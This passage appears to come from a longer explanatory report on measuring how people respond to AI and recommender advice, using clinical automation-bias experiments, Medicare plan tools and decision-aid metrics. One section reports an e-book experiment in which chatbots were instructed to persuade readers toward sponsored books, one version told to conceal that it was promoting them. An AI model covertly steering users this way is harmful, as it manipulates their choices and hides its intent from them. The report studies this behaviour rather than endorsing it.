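The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means that the user leans toward saying yes. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of diseased cases that a test or a doctor finds, which is a different quantity.)

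Lowering Ben's threshold would make him much like Ana without improving his judgement. A warning label that makes people accept less of everything would make Ana more like Ben, also without improving judgement. To make users more like Chloe, designers have to give them a way to tell good advice from bad, such as the specifications next to the recommended laptop.

These measures need a fair amount of data. If someone accepts two of five planted errors, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A share of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, which testers usually avoid by adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts. Pooling many people's answers helps with both problems, but it tends to understate d′ when people use different thresholds.

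### Lay people and wrong medical answers

*But it sounded confident* reports enough detail to calculate both measures for the public. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75.2% of judgements of accurate answers and 22.6% of judgements of inaccurate ones, which gives a d′ of 1.43 and a bias close to zero.

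Many people chose "neutral", which this calculation counts as not agreeing. Counting those answers as agreement raises the two shares to 86.4% and 42.1%. d′ falls slightly, to 1.30, but c becomes −0.45. The participants could therefore tell good answers from bad ones fairly well, but whether they leaned toward believing the chatbot depends on how neutral answers are counted.

Their success varied widely between the five inaccurate answers:

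| Subject of the inaccurate answer | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

Fewer than half the participants spotted the error about chest pain, which can be an emergency, while three-quarters spotted the one about heartburn. Each problem had only one inaccurate answer, so the results can't show whether the subject or the wording made the difference. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others.

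Inaccurate answers were probably easier to spot in the test than in real life. The order of the scenarios was fixed, and the numbering puts each inaccurate answer between two accurate ones about the same problem. Someone who had just read good advice about chest pain could notice that the next answer contradicted it, and participants could go back and change their ratings. The researchers also asked them directly whether each answer was accurate, a question that ordinary chatbot users have to think of themselves. The researchers decided which answers were accurate, without having a clinician check them.

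*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* reports more worrying results. The researchers had a language model answer 150 questions from HealthTap. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers then classed 44% of them as low-accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 people evaluated a selection of these answers along with doctors' answers. They showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice in the low-accuracy answers and to seek medical attention they didn't need. This tendency was at least as high as with doctors' answers.

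They were also no better than chance at telling whether a doctor or the AI had written an answer. Yet their average confidence in these guesses was close to 4 on a five-point scale, whether they were right or wrong.

The two studies' findings are compatible if the errors in one were easier to catch than those in the other. In one study, the researchers requested a few inaccurate answers. In the other, a model made the mistakes by itself, in answers of about 40 words to questions that often required medical knowledge. The "low accuracy" category was also loose. It included any answer whose accuracy three physicians rated "maybe" and the fourth rated "yes", so people who accepted a low-accuracy answer hadn't necessarily accepted anything a doctor would call wrong. The model was also several generations older than current ones, which presumably make different mistakes.

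Neither study recorded a decision, which is the main gap in this evidence. Participants rated advice about somebody else's symptoms and said what they would do. The small disease-screening experiment by von Felten and colleagues did record decisions, and its results were less encouraging than those of *But it sounded confident*. Even with the balanced tool, participants were only slightly more likely to switch to its answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

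Researchers need more evidence on how people decide where to seek care, because chatbots already influence that choice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health policy organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The test used written cases, so it did not measure how many patients would have followed the advice.

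A randomised trial could test whether people with a faulty chatbot do worse than people without one. Members of the public would read a description of symptoms and imagine having them. One group would use a chatbot that gives correct advice, another would use the same chatbot with errors planted in some conversations, and a third would use whatever they normally consult. Everyone would then choose between staying at home, booking an appointment and going to the emergency department. Comparing the second group's choices with the third's would answer the question, which ratings of trust can't do.

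In a conversation, the planted error could also be a missing question. *CARE-Bench* describes a case in which a chatbot should have asked a dizzy user for information before advising on the level of care. The chatbot asked only at the end of its answer, where a dizzy person might easily miss the question.

### Experiments with clinicians

More detailed evidence comes from clinicians, who, unlike patients, know enough to catch many of the errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

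| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right, so a test containing only good advice would have missed the effect. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. If inexperience makes people more vulnerable to wrong suggestions, patients are likely to be more vulnerable than any of these radiologists.

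However, every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines what the radiologists gained from right suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones. For example, a radiologist who would have been right 60% of the time alone might have gained 20 percentage points from right suggestions and lost 40 from wrong ones. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a wrong rating wasn't always the one suggested.

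*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans that included the missing comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the rate was 63.3% with and without AI. The pattern matches the mammography results, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

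The mammography experiment is now dated, and it did not test a real product. Researchers have since run large trials of AI in actual breast screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists who are vulnerable to wrong suggestions can still find more cancers with AI if it is right often enough.

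Doctors remain vulnerable to wrong recommendations from newer systems. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the AI's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

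Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set had errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

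The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even when they have had training and can ignore the advice. It doesn't show whether they do worse with flawed AI than with no AI, because no group worked without AI. Part of the 14-point difference comes from the help that the second group didn't get on three cases.

### Lower trust without rejection

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and nine doctors. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated their trust. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation was right, and they gained ten points for a good decision or lost ten for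 a bad one.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They accepted 83.5% of the right ones. Feedback did not seem to make them much more cautious. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and participants accepted 51% of the later ones. The later errors may have been harder to spot.

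Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest that self-reported trust can't replace counting what people accept. A trust survey alone would have picked up the lower ratings and might have reassured the tool's maker that users could sense when it was wrong. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-reports.

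Still, nurses who accepted a recommendation weren't always deferring to it. Nurses don't usually make diagnoses alone, and the researchers did not intend to test whether they could. The experiment had no group that saw the cases without recommendations, so we can't know how many of the 11 errors a careful nurse could have caught. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, because one group had only 45 seconds per case. Leaving those out raises acceptance only slightly, to 51.7% for wrong advice and 86.9% for right advice.

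Dermatologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, showed them an AI's rating and let them revise their own. They told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate. It was wrong on five images, which appeared in a different order for each participant.

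Dermatologists kept their right answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but corrected their wrong answer only 10% of the time when the AI was right, so the first figure alone would overstate their judgement. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
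| Lay people rating accuracy (*But it sounded confident*) | 75.2% | 22.6% | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| Nurses and doctors (Choudhury and colleagues) | 83.5% | 50.0% | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Dermatologists, disagreements only (Küper and colleagues) | 10.0% | 14.4% | −0.22 | 1.17 |

The dermatologists' resistance to wrong advice came entirely from a strong tendency to reject advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were no better than chance at judging when to accept its advice. The scoring may have made them look slightly worse than they were, because a rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for any lesion, so a doctor who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion got no credit. But on average, they moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating, so their reliance on it was low regardless of the scoring.

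The table doesn't show that lay people have better judgement than clinicians. The lay participants rated answers instead of acting on them, and the errors in the three studies weren't equally hard to spot. The dermatologists' row also leaves out every case in which they already agreed with the AI, which lowers both acceptance rates. Sensitivity and bias depend on the people and errors tested, so comparisons are safest within one experiment, for example between two designs of the same app.

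### Error rates and missing consequences

All these experiments used a high share of wrong advice: 21% for the dermatologists, 30% in the main set of mammograms, 33% for the lay participants, and about half for the doctors in Pakistan and the nurses. Participants who notice that many errors may become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how often people would follow a rare error from a tool that had worked well for months. Similarly, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when the images they read contain more cancers than usual.

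The error rate also determines what counts as a good decision. More than half the advice in Choudhury and colleagues' study was wrong, so the nurses and doctors should have leaned slightly toward rejecting it. They leaned toward accepting it, which made them look too trusting. With the same acceptance rates, they would be too sceptical of a tool that was right 80% of the time. They would make good decisions in 77% of cases (0.8 × 83.5% + 0.2 × 50%), compared with 80% if they accepted everything.

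If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, users with their sensitivity would do best with a threshold at which they accept 97% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would then make good decisions in 81% of cases. A tester who saw only the 82% would call it severe over-reliance, although these users could do no better without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

That changes if following wrong advice does more damage than rejecting right advice. The best threshold depends on the error rate and the two costs together:

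best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share right × cost of rejecting right advice)]

If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best threshold for a tool that is right 80% of the time is ln[(0.2 × 4) / (0.8 × 1)] = ln(1) = 0, which favours neither accepting nor rejecting. The participants' bias of −0.49 is then too trusting again. A tester therefore can't call an acceptance rate for planted errors too high without first estimating how often the real recommender is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A tester can also give separate groups different error rates, such as 10% and 50%, to see how much the error rate affects behaviour.

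Using imaginary cases is a further weakness, because a wrong decision hurts nobody. A participant who earns the same whatever they decide has little reason to look up a drug, whereas a real patient with chest pain may ring a relative or call an ambulance regardless of what a chatbot recommends. Real patients may also be frightened, in pain or short of money, and less able to check anything. Studies with imaginary cases could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often patients follow wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues' points gave participants some reason to try, but losing ten points is very different from missing a heart attack.

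Sánchez also treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, and concludes that the evidence does not establish the size or duration of the harm from relying on AI. Planted errors are most useful for comparing two versions of a product under the same conditions, and much less useful for predicting how many patients will follow bad advice at home.

### Testing without misleading patients

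A tester can't give real patients wrong medical advice to see whether they notice. The patients who don't notice matter most to the test, and they are the ones it would harm. Explaining the deception afterwards doesn't help someone who has already stayed at home with a heart attack. Asking for consent doesn't help much either, because patients who know that some of the advice is false will stop relying on it and may reject the correct advice too. A shopping site can run such a test with less risk, because it can recommend an unsuitable laptop and cancel the order before the customer pays, but it still has to justify the deception.

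Written cases avoid the danger, and the tester can give every participant the same information. But participants don't have to describe their own symptoms, which is where many real conversations with a chatbot go wrong. Simulated consultations include some of this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models as diagnostic aids have used static text or structured tasks. Its experiment gave doctors spoken AI support while they were still questioning a simulated patient and forming a view. To test a patient-facing chatbot, the tester can plant errors in it and have healthy volunteers learn a set of symptoms and describe them to it in their own words.

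Testers can also study mistakes a system has already made in ordinary use. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. These clinicians were treating real patients and had good reason to be careful, so deference to wrong advice also happens outside artificial experiments.

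But natural errors don't come with correct recommendations for the same cases to compare them with. They may be concentrated among unusual patients, and reviewers have to find them first. A reviewer who finds an error while the patient is still following it has to step in, which ends the observation. Researchers could combine the two approaches by showing healthy volunteers de-identified conversations in which a chatbot gave bad advice, alongside others in which it gave good advice. This would test responses to real errors without requiring any patient to act on them.

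## Testing choices that have no single right answer

A planted error only works if the recommendation is wrong for the person who receives it, and for many choices nobody can say in advance what would be wrong. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer can have surgery, which may leave him incontinent or impotent, or have regular check-ups and treat the cancer only if it advances. Doctors regard both as reasonable, and which suits him better depends on how much he dreads the side effects compared with living with an untreated tumour. This is a *preference-sensitive decision*, meaning that the best of several reasonable options depends on what the person values. Choosing an insurance plan or a novel is also preference-sensitive, though less is at stake.

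Accuracy scores can be badly misleading for these decisions. Suppose that 60 of 100 men with this cancer would prefer surgery if they understood both options, and 40 would prefer check-ups. A panel of surgeons who have seen only the men's scans picks surgery for all 100. A chatbot that recommends surgery to everyone agrees with the panel every time, but gives 40 men advice that doesn't suit them. A chatbot that asks each man what matters to him, and gets every recommendation right, agrees with the panel only 60% of the time.

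When a choice has no single right answer, testers can randomise which option the recommender promotes and measure how far people's choices follow. They can also compare each person's choice with that person's own values.

### Randomising what the recommender promotes

In a randomised promotion test, chance decides which option the recommender pushes for each user. If a chatbot emphasises surgery to half the men and check-ups to the other half, the difference between the two groups' choices measures the effect of the emphasis:

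pull = share choosing an option when it is promoted − share choosing it when another option is promoted

If 58% of men choose surgery when the chatbot promotes it and 41% do when the chatbot promotes check-ups, the pull is 17 percentage points. No individual has necessarily made a mistake. But for at least 17 men in 100, random assignment to one version of the chatbot decided whether they had an operation, so their own values can't have settled it. A paired audit of the chatbot's answers could show that the emphasis had changed, but not that anyone had acted on it.

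With a large catalogue, the tester can promote a random fifth of the products. If promotion has no effect, people will choose promoted products about 20% of the time, whatever their tastes and however good the products are. A shop's ordinary sales figures can't provide this baseline, because shops tend to promote products they already expect to sell.

In medicine, the method is defensible only if every option is reasonable for the patient and everyone gets the same facts. Even then, testing volunteers with imaginary cases is safer than testing patients. Another limitation is that the method measures the effect of a deliberate push, which may be stronger than any push in the actual product.

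### The e-book experiments

The e-book study by Salvi and colleagues is a large test of this kind. The participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40, expecting to receive it afterwards. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid participants the book's price instead, but nobody knew this while the experiments were running. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them randomly marked as sponsored. The search engine showed ten books per page, with two randomly chosen sponsored books at the top.

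The first experiment, in January 2026, had 1,209 participants and compared three versions of the shop: the search engine, a chatbot that put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, and a chatbot told to persuade readers to choose sponsored books. The second, in February, gave 803 other people one of two versions of the persuasive chatbot. One warned them that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The other was told to conceal that it was promoting books. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

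| | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after the debriefing | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 39.9% |
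| Persuasive chatbot told to conceal it | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 14.6% |

The two chatbots in the first experiment give the clearest comparison. Both put the sponsored book first in the same interface, so the 34.4-point difference between them is due to the instruction to persuade. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot added only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

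The persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it praised nearly all the sponsored books in superlatives. But readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, since the chatbots picked their tactics in response to each conversation. The chatbots often made flattering claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue, but they seldom said anything demonstrably false about a book, so a tester who only checked facts would have missed most of the steering.

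More than half the readers still chose a sponsored book when they saw the warning and labels. That share was only 5.7 points lower than without them, though the 95% interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison lacks the full protection of randomisation.

Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent made it less persuasive, but also made the persuasion very hard to notice. Readers chose sponsored books 21 points more often than chance, compared with 41 points for the chatbot that persuaded openly. With the concealing chatbot, 14.6% of readers reported bias, not significantly more than the roughly 11% who reported it when the shop only put sponsored books first.

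The researchers also asked everyone who reported bias to name the promoted books. Among users of the openly persuasive chatbot, 80.1% of the named books were sponsored, so people who noticed the persuasion could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. But most people didn't notice. If everyone who reported no bias is scored as zero, average detection was 17.9% for this chatbot, 9.5% for the one that concealed its intent and 35.1% for the one with labels. The last figure is low for people who had been explicitly warned. Some may not have considered an openly labelled promotion to be bias, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label without applying it to what the chatbot was telling them.

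### Did the persuaded readers lose anything?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had only gone along with the chatbot should have readily taken the money.

The sponsored book was a random pick from five that matched the reader's request, and the whole catalogue came from lists of popular titles, so it would often have suited the reader as well as the other four. A reader with no strong favourite loses little by being persuaded to choose one good novel over another, and may even enjoy it more after an enthusiastic introduction.

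The other possibility is that the test was too blunt to show a loss. It registers one only when the value of a reader's book falls from above $1 to below it. If the chatbot talks a reader out of a book worth $6 to her and into one worth $2, she is $4 worse off but turns down the dollar either way. A reader who goes from a book worth 80 cents to one worth 20 cents takes the dollar either way. The test also took place minutes after the sales pitch, before anyone had started reading.

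Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion redirected about 34 readers in 100 to a sponsored book. If the share keeping their books had fallen by 20 points among those 34, it would have fallen by about seven points overall. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 16.5, so a 20-point fall among the redirected readers is unlikely unless persuasion also made the other readers more likely to keep their books. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that persuasion didn't leave many more readers with books they would trade for a dollar. It gives little evidence about readers who ended up with a decent book instead of one they would have loved, which is a bigger limitation than the sample size.

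Nearly two-thirds of participants took $1 over a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. Many of them evidently didn't care much about the book, whichever version of the shop they had used. A better test would offer each reader a random amount between, say, 25 cents and $8, and record how many keep the book at each amount. Another test could have readers rank some books before using the chatbot, then let them exchange the book they chose for their original favourite.

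The researchers let participants choose again after a debriefing that revealed which books were sponsored. Of the 152 people who had kept a book after using the openly persuasive chatbot, 26 switched to the dollar, or about one in six. Of the 133 who had kept a book after using the search engine, ten switched, or about one in 13. A few people in each group switched from the dollar to a book.

The share of users who kept their books fell by about five points with all three persuasive chatbots, including the one that labeled sponsored books. Since that chatbot's users could already see which books were sponsored, at least part of the fall was probably a reaction to the debriefing itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. Some people may have felt annoyed, and others may have guessed what the researchers expected. But some who regretted their choice may have stuck to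 it because they had made it only minutes earlier and people like to be consistent.

### Earlier experiments on shops and ratings

Before chatbots, most recommenders displayed a list of products or a predicted rating. Shops often judged them by counting clicks, which gives the recommender credit for many product views that would have happened anyway. A shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat a minute later.

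Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how Amazon's recommendations affected what people clicked on. They couldn't switch the recommendations off, so they searched the browsing logs of 2.1 million people, from September 2013 to May 2014, for natural experiments. They found over 4,000 products whose visits suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed roughly constant. Since interest in the recommended products had not risen separately, they could attribute the extra clicks on those products to the recommendations.

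Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommended books. A mention on television brings 1,000 extra visitors, who click on recommendations 30 times, or 3% of the time. If recommendations also cause clicks on 3% of the usual visits, they cause only three of the usual 12 clicks, and the other nine visitors would have found the recommended book another way.

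Sharma and colleagues estimated that recommendations on Amazon caused clicks on about 3% of visits, and that at least 75% of the usual clicks would probably have happened without them. About 30% of Amazon page views came through recommendations, but if the estimate holds across the site, recommendations caused only about 8% of page views. Sharma and colleagues note that this is similar to the result of a randomised experiment by Belluf and colleagues, who withheld recommendations from some of the 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site for a month in 2012. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%.

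The 75% figure does not apply to every recommender. The products were more popular than average, e-books were over-represented, and the recommendations were lists of what other customers had bought, not tailored to the individual. The logs recorded page views and did not reliably show purchases. A list that leaves most choices unchanged is also very different from a chatbot that argues for a product.

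In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), other researchers altered some of the predicted ratings that people saw while rating films. People's own ratings moved toward the altered predictions. One question behind the experiments, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, was whether a system could make someone rate a "bad" film "good".

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports experiments in which a system's ratings influenced people's own ratings of television programmes, even though people gave theirs immediately after watching. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) went on to investigate whether displaying the system's ratings differently would reduce the effect.

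These experiments can't show whether viewers enjoyed a programme more or just gave it a higher number. Either possibility is a problem for testers, because if a recommender can change how people rate a programme they have just watched, asking them afterwards whether they like what they chose partly measures how persuasive the recommender was.

### Checking a choice against the person's values

Developers of patient decision aids have worked on this problem for decades. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for a medical decision and helps patients work out what matters to them, usually without recommending an answer. Because there is no correct choice to score, researchers assess how well the patient decided:

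| Measure | What the patient answers | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Factual questions about the options and their risks | Share answered correctly, often with a pass mark |
| Match between values and choice | How much each consequence matters, such as avoiding an operation | Share of patients who chose the option their values favour |
| Decisional conflict | Up to 16 statements about feeling unsure, uninformed or unsupported | Each from 0 to 4; the average × 25 gives 0 to 100 |
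| Regret | Five statements some time later, such as "I would make the same choice again" | Each from 1 to 5, with 5 the most regret; (average − 1) × 25 gives 0 to 100 |

Researchers often combine the top two measures and call a choice *informed* only if the patient passes the knowledge test and chooses in line with their values. For example, suppose 100 patients with a slipped disc can have surgery or wait for it to heal. Sixty pass the test, and 45 of them choose in line with their values. Of the 40 who fail, 28 also choose in line with their values. The match rate is 73%, but only 45% made an informed choice, and the other 28 may have matched by luck.

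Knowledge scores depend on who writes the questions. If a chatbot explains the benefits of surgery at length but barely mentions the recovery, its patients will do well on a quiz about the benefits. Someone independent of the recommender should therefore write the questions, and they should cover what the patient needed to know, even if the chatbot didn't mention it.

The match rate can be high by chance. If 80% of patients most want to avoid an operation and 80% choose to wait, 68% will match even if their choices have nothing to do with their values (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, just as it does for agreement between experts, and would be zero here. The tester also has to decide which option a given set of values favours, which is hard when someone wants quick relief but also dreads surgery.

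A low decisional conflict score is ambiguous too. A patient may feel sure because they have thought the choice through, or because a confident-sounding chatbot left out the drawbacks. Understanding a hard trade-off may also leave a patient more torn than before. A fall in conflict is a good sign if the patient's knowledge has risen, but rather worrying otherwise.

Regret can be measured after patients have lived with their choice, but it depends heavily on luck. A man who chose surgery for good reasons may regret it because he became incontinent. Another may be content because his operation went well, even though he had simply deferred to a chatbot that pushed surgery. Neither will find out how the other option would have turned out for him. The e-book debriefing also suggests that regret depends on what people know about the advice, and most patients will never receive a debriefing. Finding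 out whether patients are better off in the long run requires a separate follow-up.

The hardest problem is that advice can change the values the tester uses to judge the choice. Suppose that before using a chatbot, 50 of the 100 patients with a slipped disc care most about quick relief and 50 about avoiding an operation. The chatbot emphasizes how miserable back pain is. Afterwards, 70 care most about quick relief and have surgery, while the other 30 still want to avoid an operation and wait. If the tester asks about values only at the end, all 100 choices match those values, but only 80 match the values patients started with.

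Such a change isn't necessarily manipulation. Many patients have never considered an operation before, and someone who learns what months of back pain are like may have good reason to give relief more weight. The 20 patients who changed may have learned something or given in to pressure, and the match rate is the same either way.

Randomising which option the chatbot promotes can help separate the effect of promotion on patients' values from the effect of learning the facts. The tester asks patients what they value before and after the conversation, gives everyone the same facts, and randomises whether the chatbot promotes surgery or waiting. If the surgery group comes to care more about quick relief than the waiting group, the difference comes from the promotion. As in the two-step tests, a third group should answer the questions both times without receiving a recommendation.

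### Pricing the benefit of a Medicare drug plan

Insurance is a useful test case because part of a plan's value is money. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, covers prescription drugs through private plans that differ in their premiums and in what they charge for each drug. *Machine-Based Expert Recommendations And Insurance Choices Among Medicare Part D Enrollees* (Bundorf, Polyakova and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomised trial of a website that helped people choose among these plans. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) then analysed how the advice worked.

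The trial took place in California at the end of 2016, when people could choose from 22 plans. The researchers invited 29,451 patients of a large medical group and randomly assigned the 1,185 who enrolled to one of three groups. One group received links to public information, such as Medicare's own plan finder. Another used a tool that imported their drug list from their medical records and showed each plan's expected total cost and Medicare's star rating of its quality. The last group used a version of the tool that also gave each plan a score out of 100, combining the cost and the stars, and marked the three highest-scoring plans as "recommended for you". Both versions listed the plans in order of score, so a difference between these two groups can't be due to the order.

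In the group with public information, 28% switched plans. The share was one percentage point higher with the basic tool, which could be chance, and eight points higher with the scores. People with the scores also cut their expected costs by $94 more than people with public information did. With the basic tool, the extra saving was about half that and not statistically significant.

The $94 is an *intention-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being offered a tool, counting people who never used it. Since 81% of the group logged in, the average saving among people who used the tool was 94 / 0.81, or $116. This calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on people who never logged in, which is reasonable because participants didn't know which version they had until they logged in. The paper describes the cost measure as monthly at one point, but the amounts are plausible only as yearly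 figures. People who switched after seeing the scores saved $595 on average, while a full year in the recommended plan would have cost a typical person $843.

The other measures gave mixed results. The share of people who were very satisfied with how they chose was 39% with public information and eight points higher with the scores, but decisional conflict, or how unsure they felt about their decision, did not measurably change. The share who spent more than an hour choosing rose from 75% to 83%. A tester who assumed that good advice saves time would have counted this increase against the tool.

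An acceptance rate would have been especially misleading. Even in the group that never saw a score, 39% ended up in one of the three plans the tool would have recommended. The share was only five or six percentage points higher with either version of the tool, and that increase was uncertain. If the maker had advertised that about 45% of users chose a recommended plan, most of those users would have chosen one without the tool.

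The saving is also an incomplete measure of the benefit. It was estimated from the drugs people were taking when the trial began. Someone who expects to fall ill may sensibly pay more for broader cover, and someone who has had trouble with an insurer may pay more to avoid it. The score took little account of either concern because it combined only cost and star ratings, using the scoring company's formula.

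Bundorf and colleagues found signs that the score changed how people weighed the features of a plan. From the plans people chose, they estimated that users of the basic tool valued an extra star at $740. For users who also saw the score, the estimate was $257 lower. Both groups saw the same costs and stars, so the score added no new information about the plans. The researchers conclude that the score affected how people valued what they already knew, and they worry that algorithms could shift people's preferences toward those of the algorithm's designers. The peer-reviewed version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), keeps the distinction between learning about a product and learning how to value it.

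A simpler explanation is that users deferred to the score. In a model based on choices, a user who picks a plan because it is labeled "recommended for you" will look like someone who weighs cost and quality the way the score does, even though their values may not have changed. To tell changed values from deference, the researchers would have had to ask people directly how much they cared about cost and quality, both before and after they saw the score.

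The uncertainty also affects any dollar estimate of the whole benefit. The researchers estimated that people who choose with the preferences of the public-information group lose $82 a year on average, and those with the basic-tool group's preferences lose $55. Both calculations treat the preferences of people who saw the score as the true ones, which guarantees that the score comes out ahead. If the basic-tool group's preferences were the standard instead, the people who followed the score would lose out. The reduction in expected drug costs doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the firmer result, though it leaves out everything else people care about.

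According to *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, a broad rollout of the tool could save Medicare beneficiaries as much as $680 million. But the participants were not representative of the whole country. They came from a wealthy area and were comfortable with computers, and even without the tool they switched plans nearly three times as often as the national average of about 10%.

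Even among people with access to the tool, those who used it were already more inclined to shop around. In the group with scores, users switched plans 27 points more often than people who never logged in, but the estimated effect of using the tool from the randomised comparison was only ten points. The other 17 points came from that existing difference between users and non-users. The patients whose choices the tool would probably have changed the most were the least likely to sign up for the trial.

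## Following what happens afterwards

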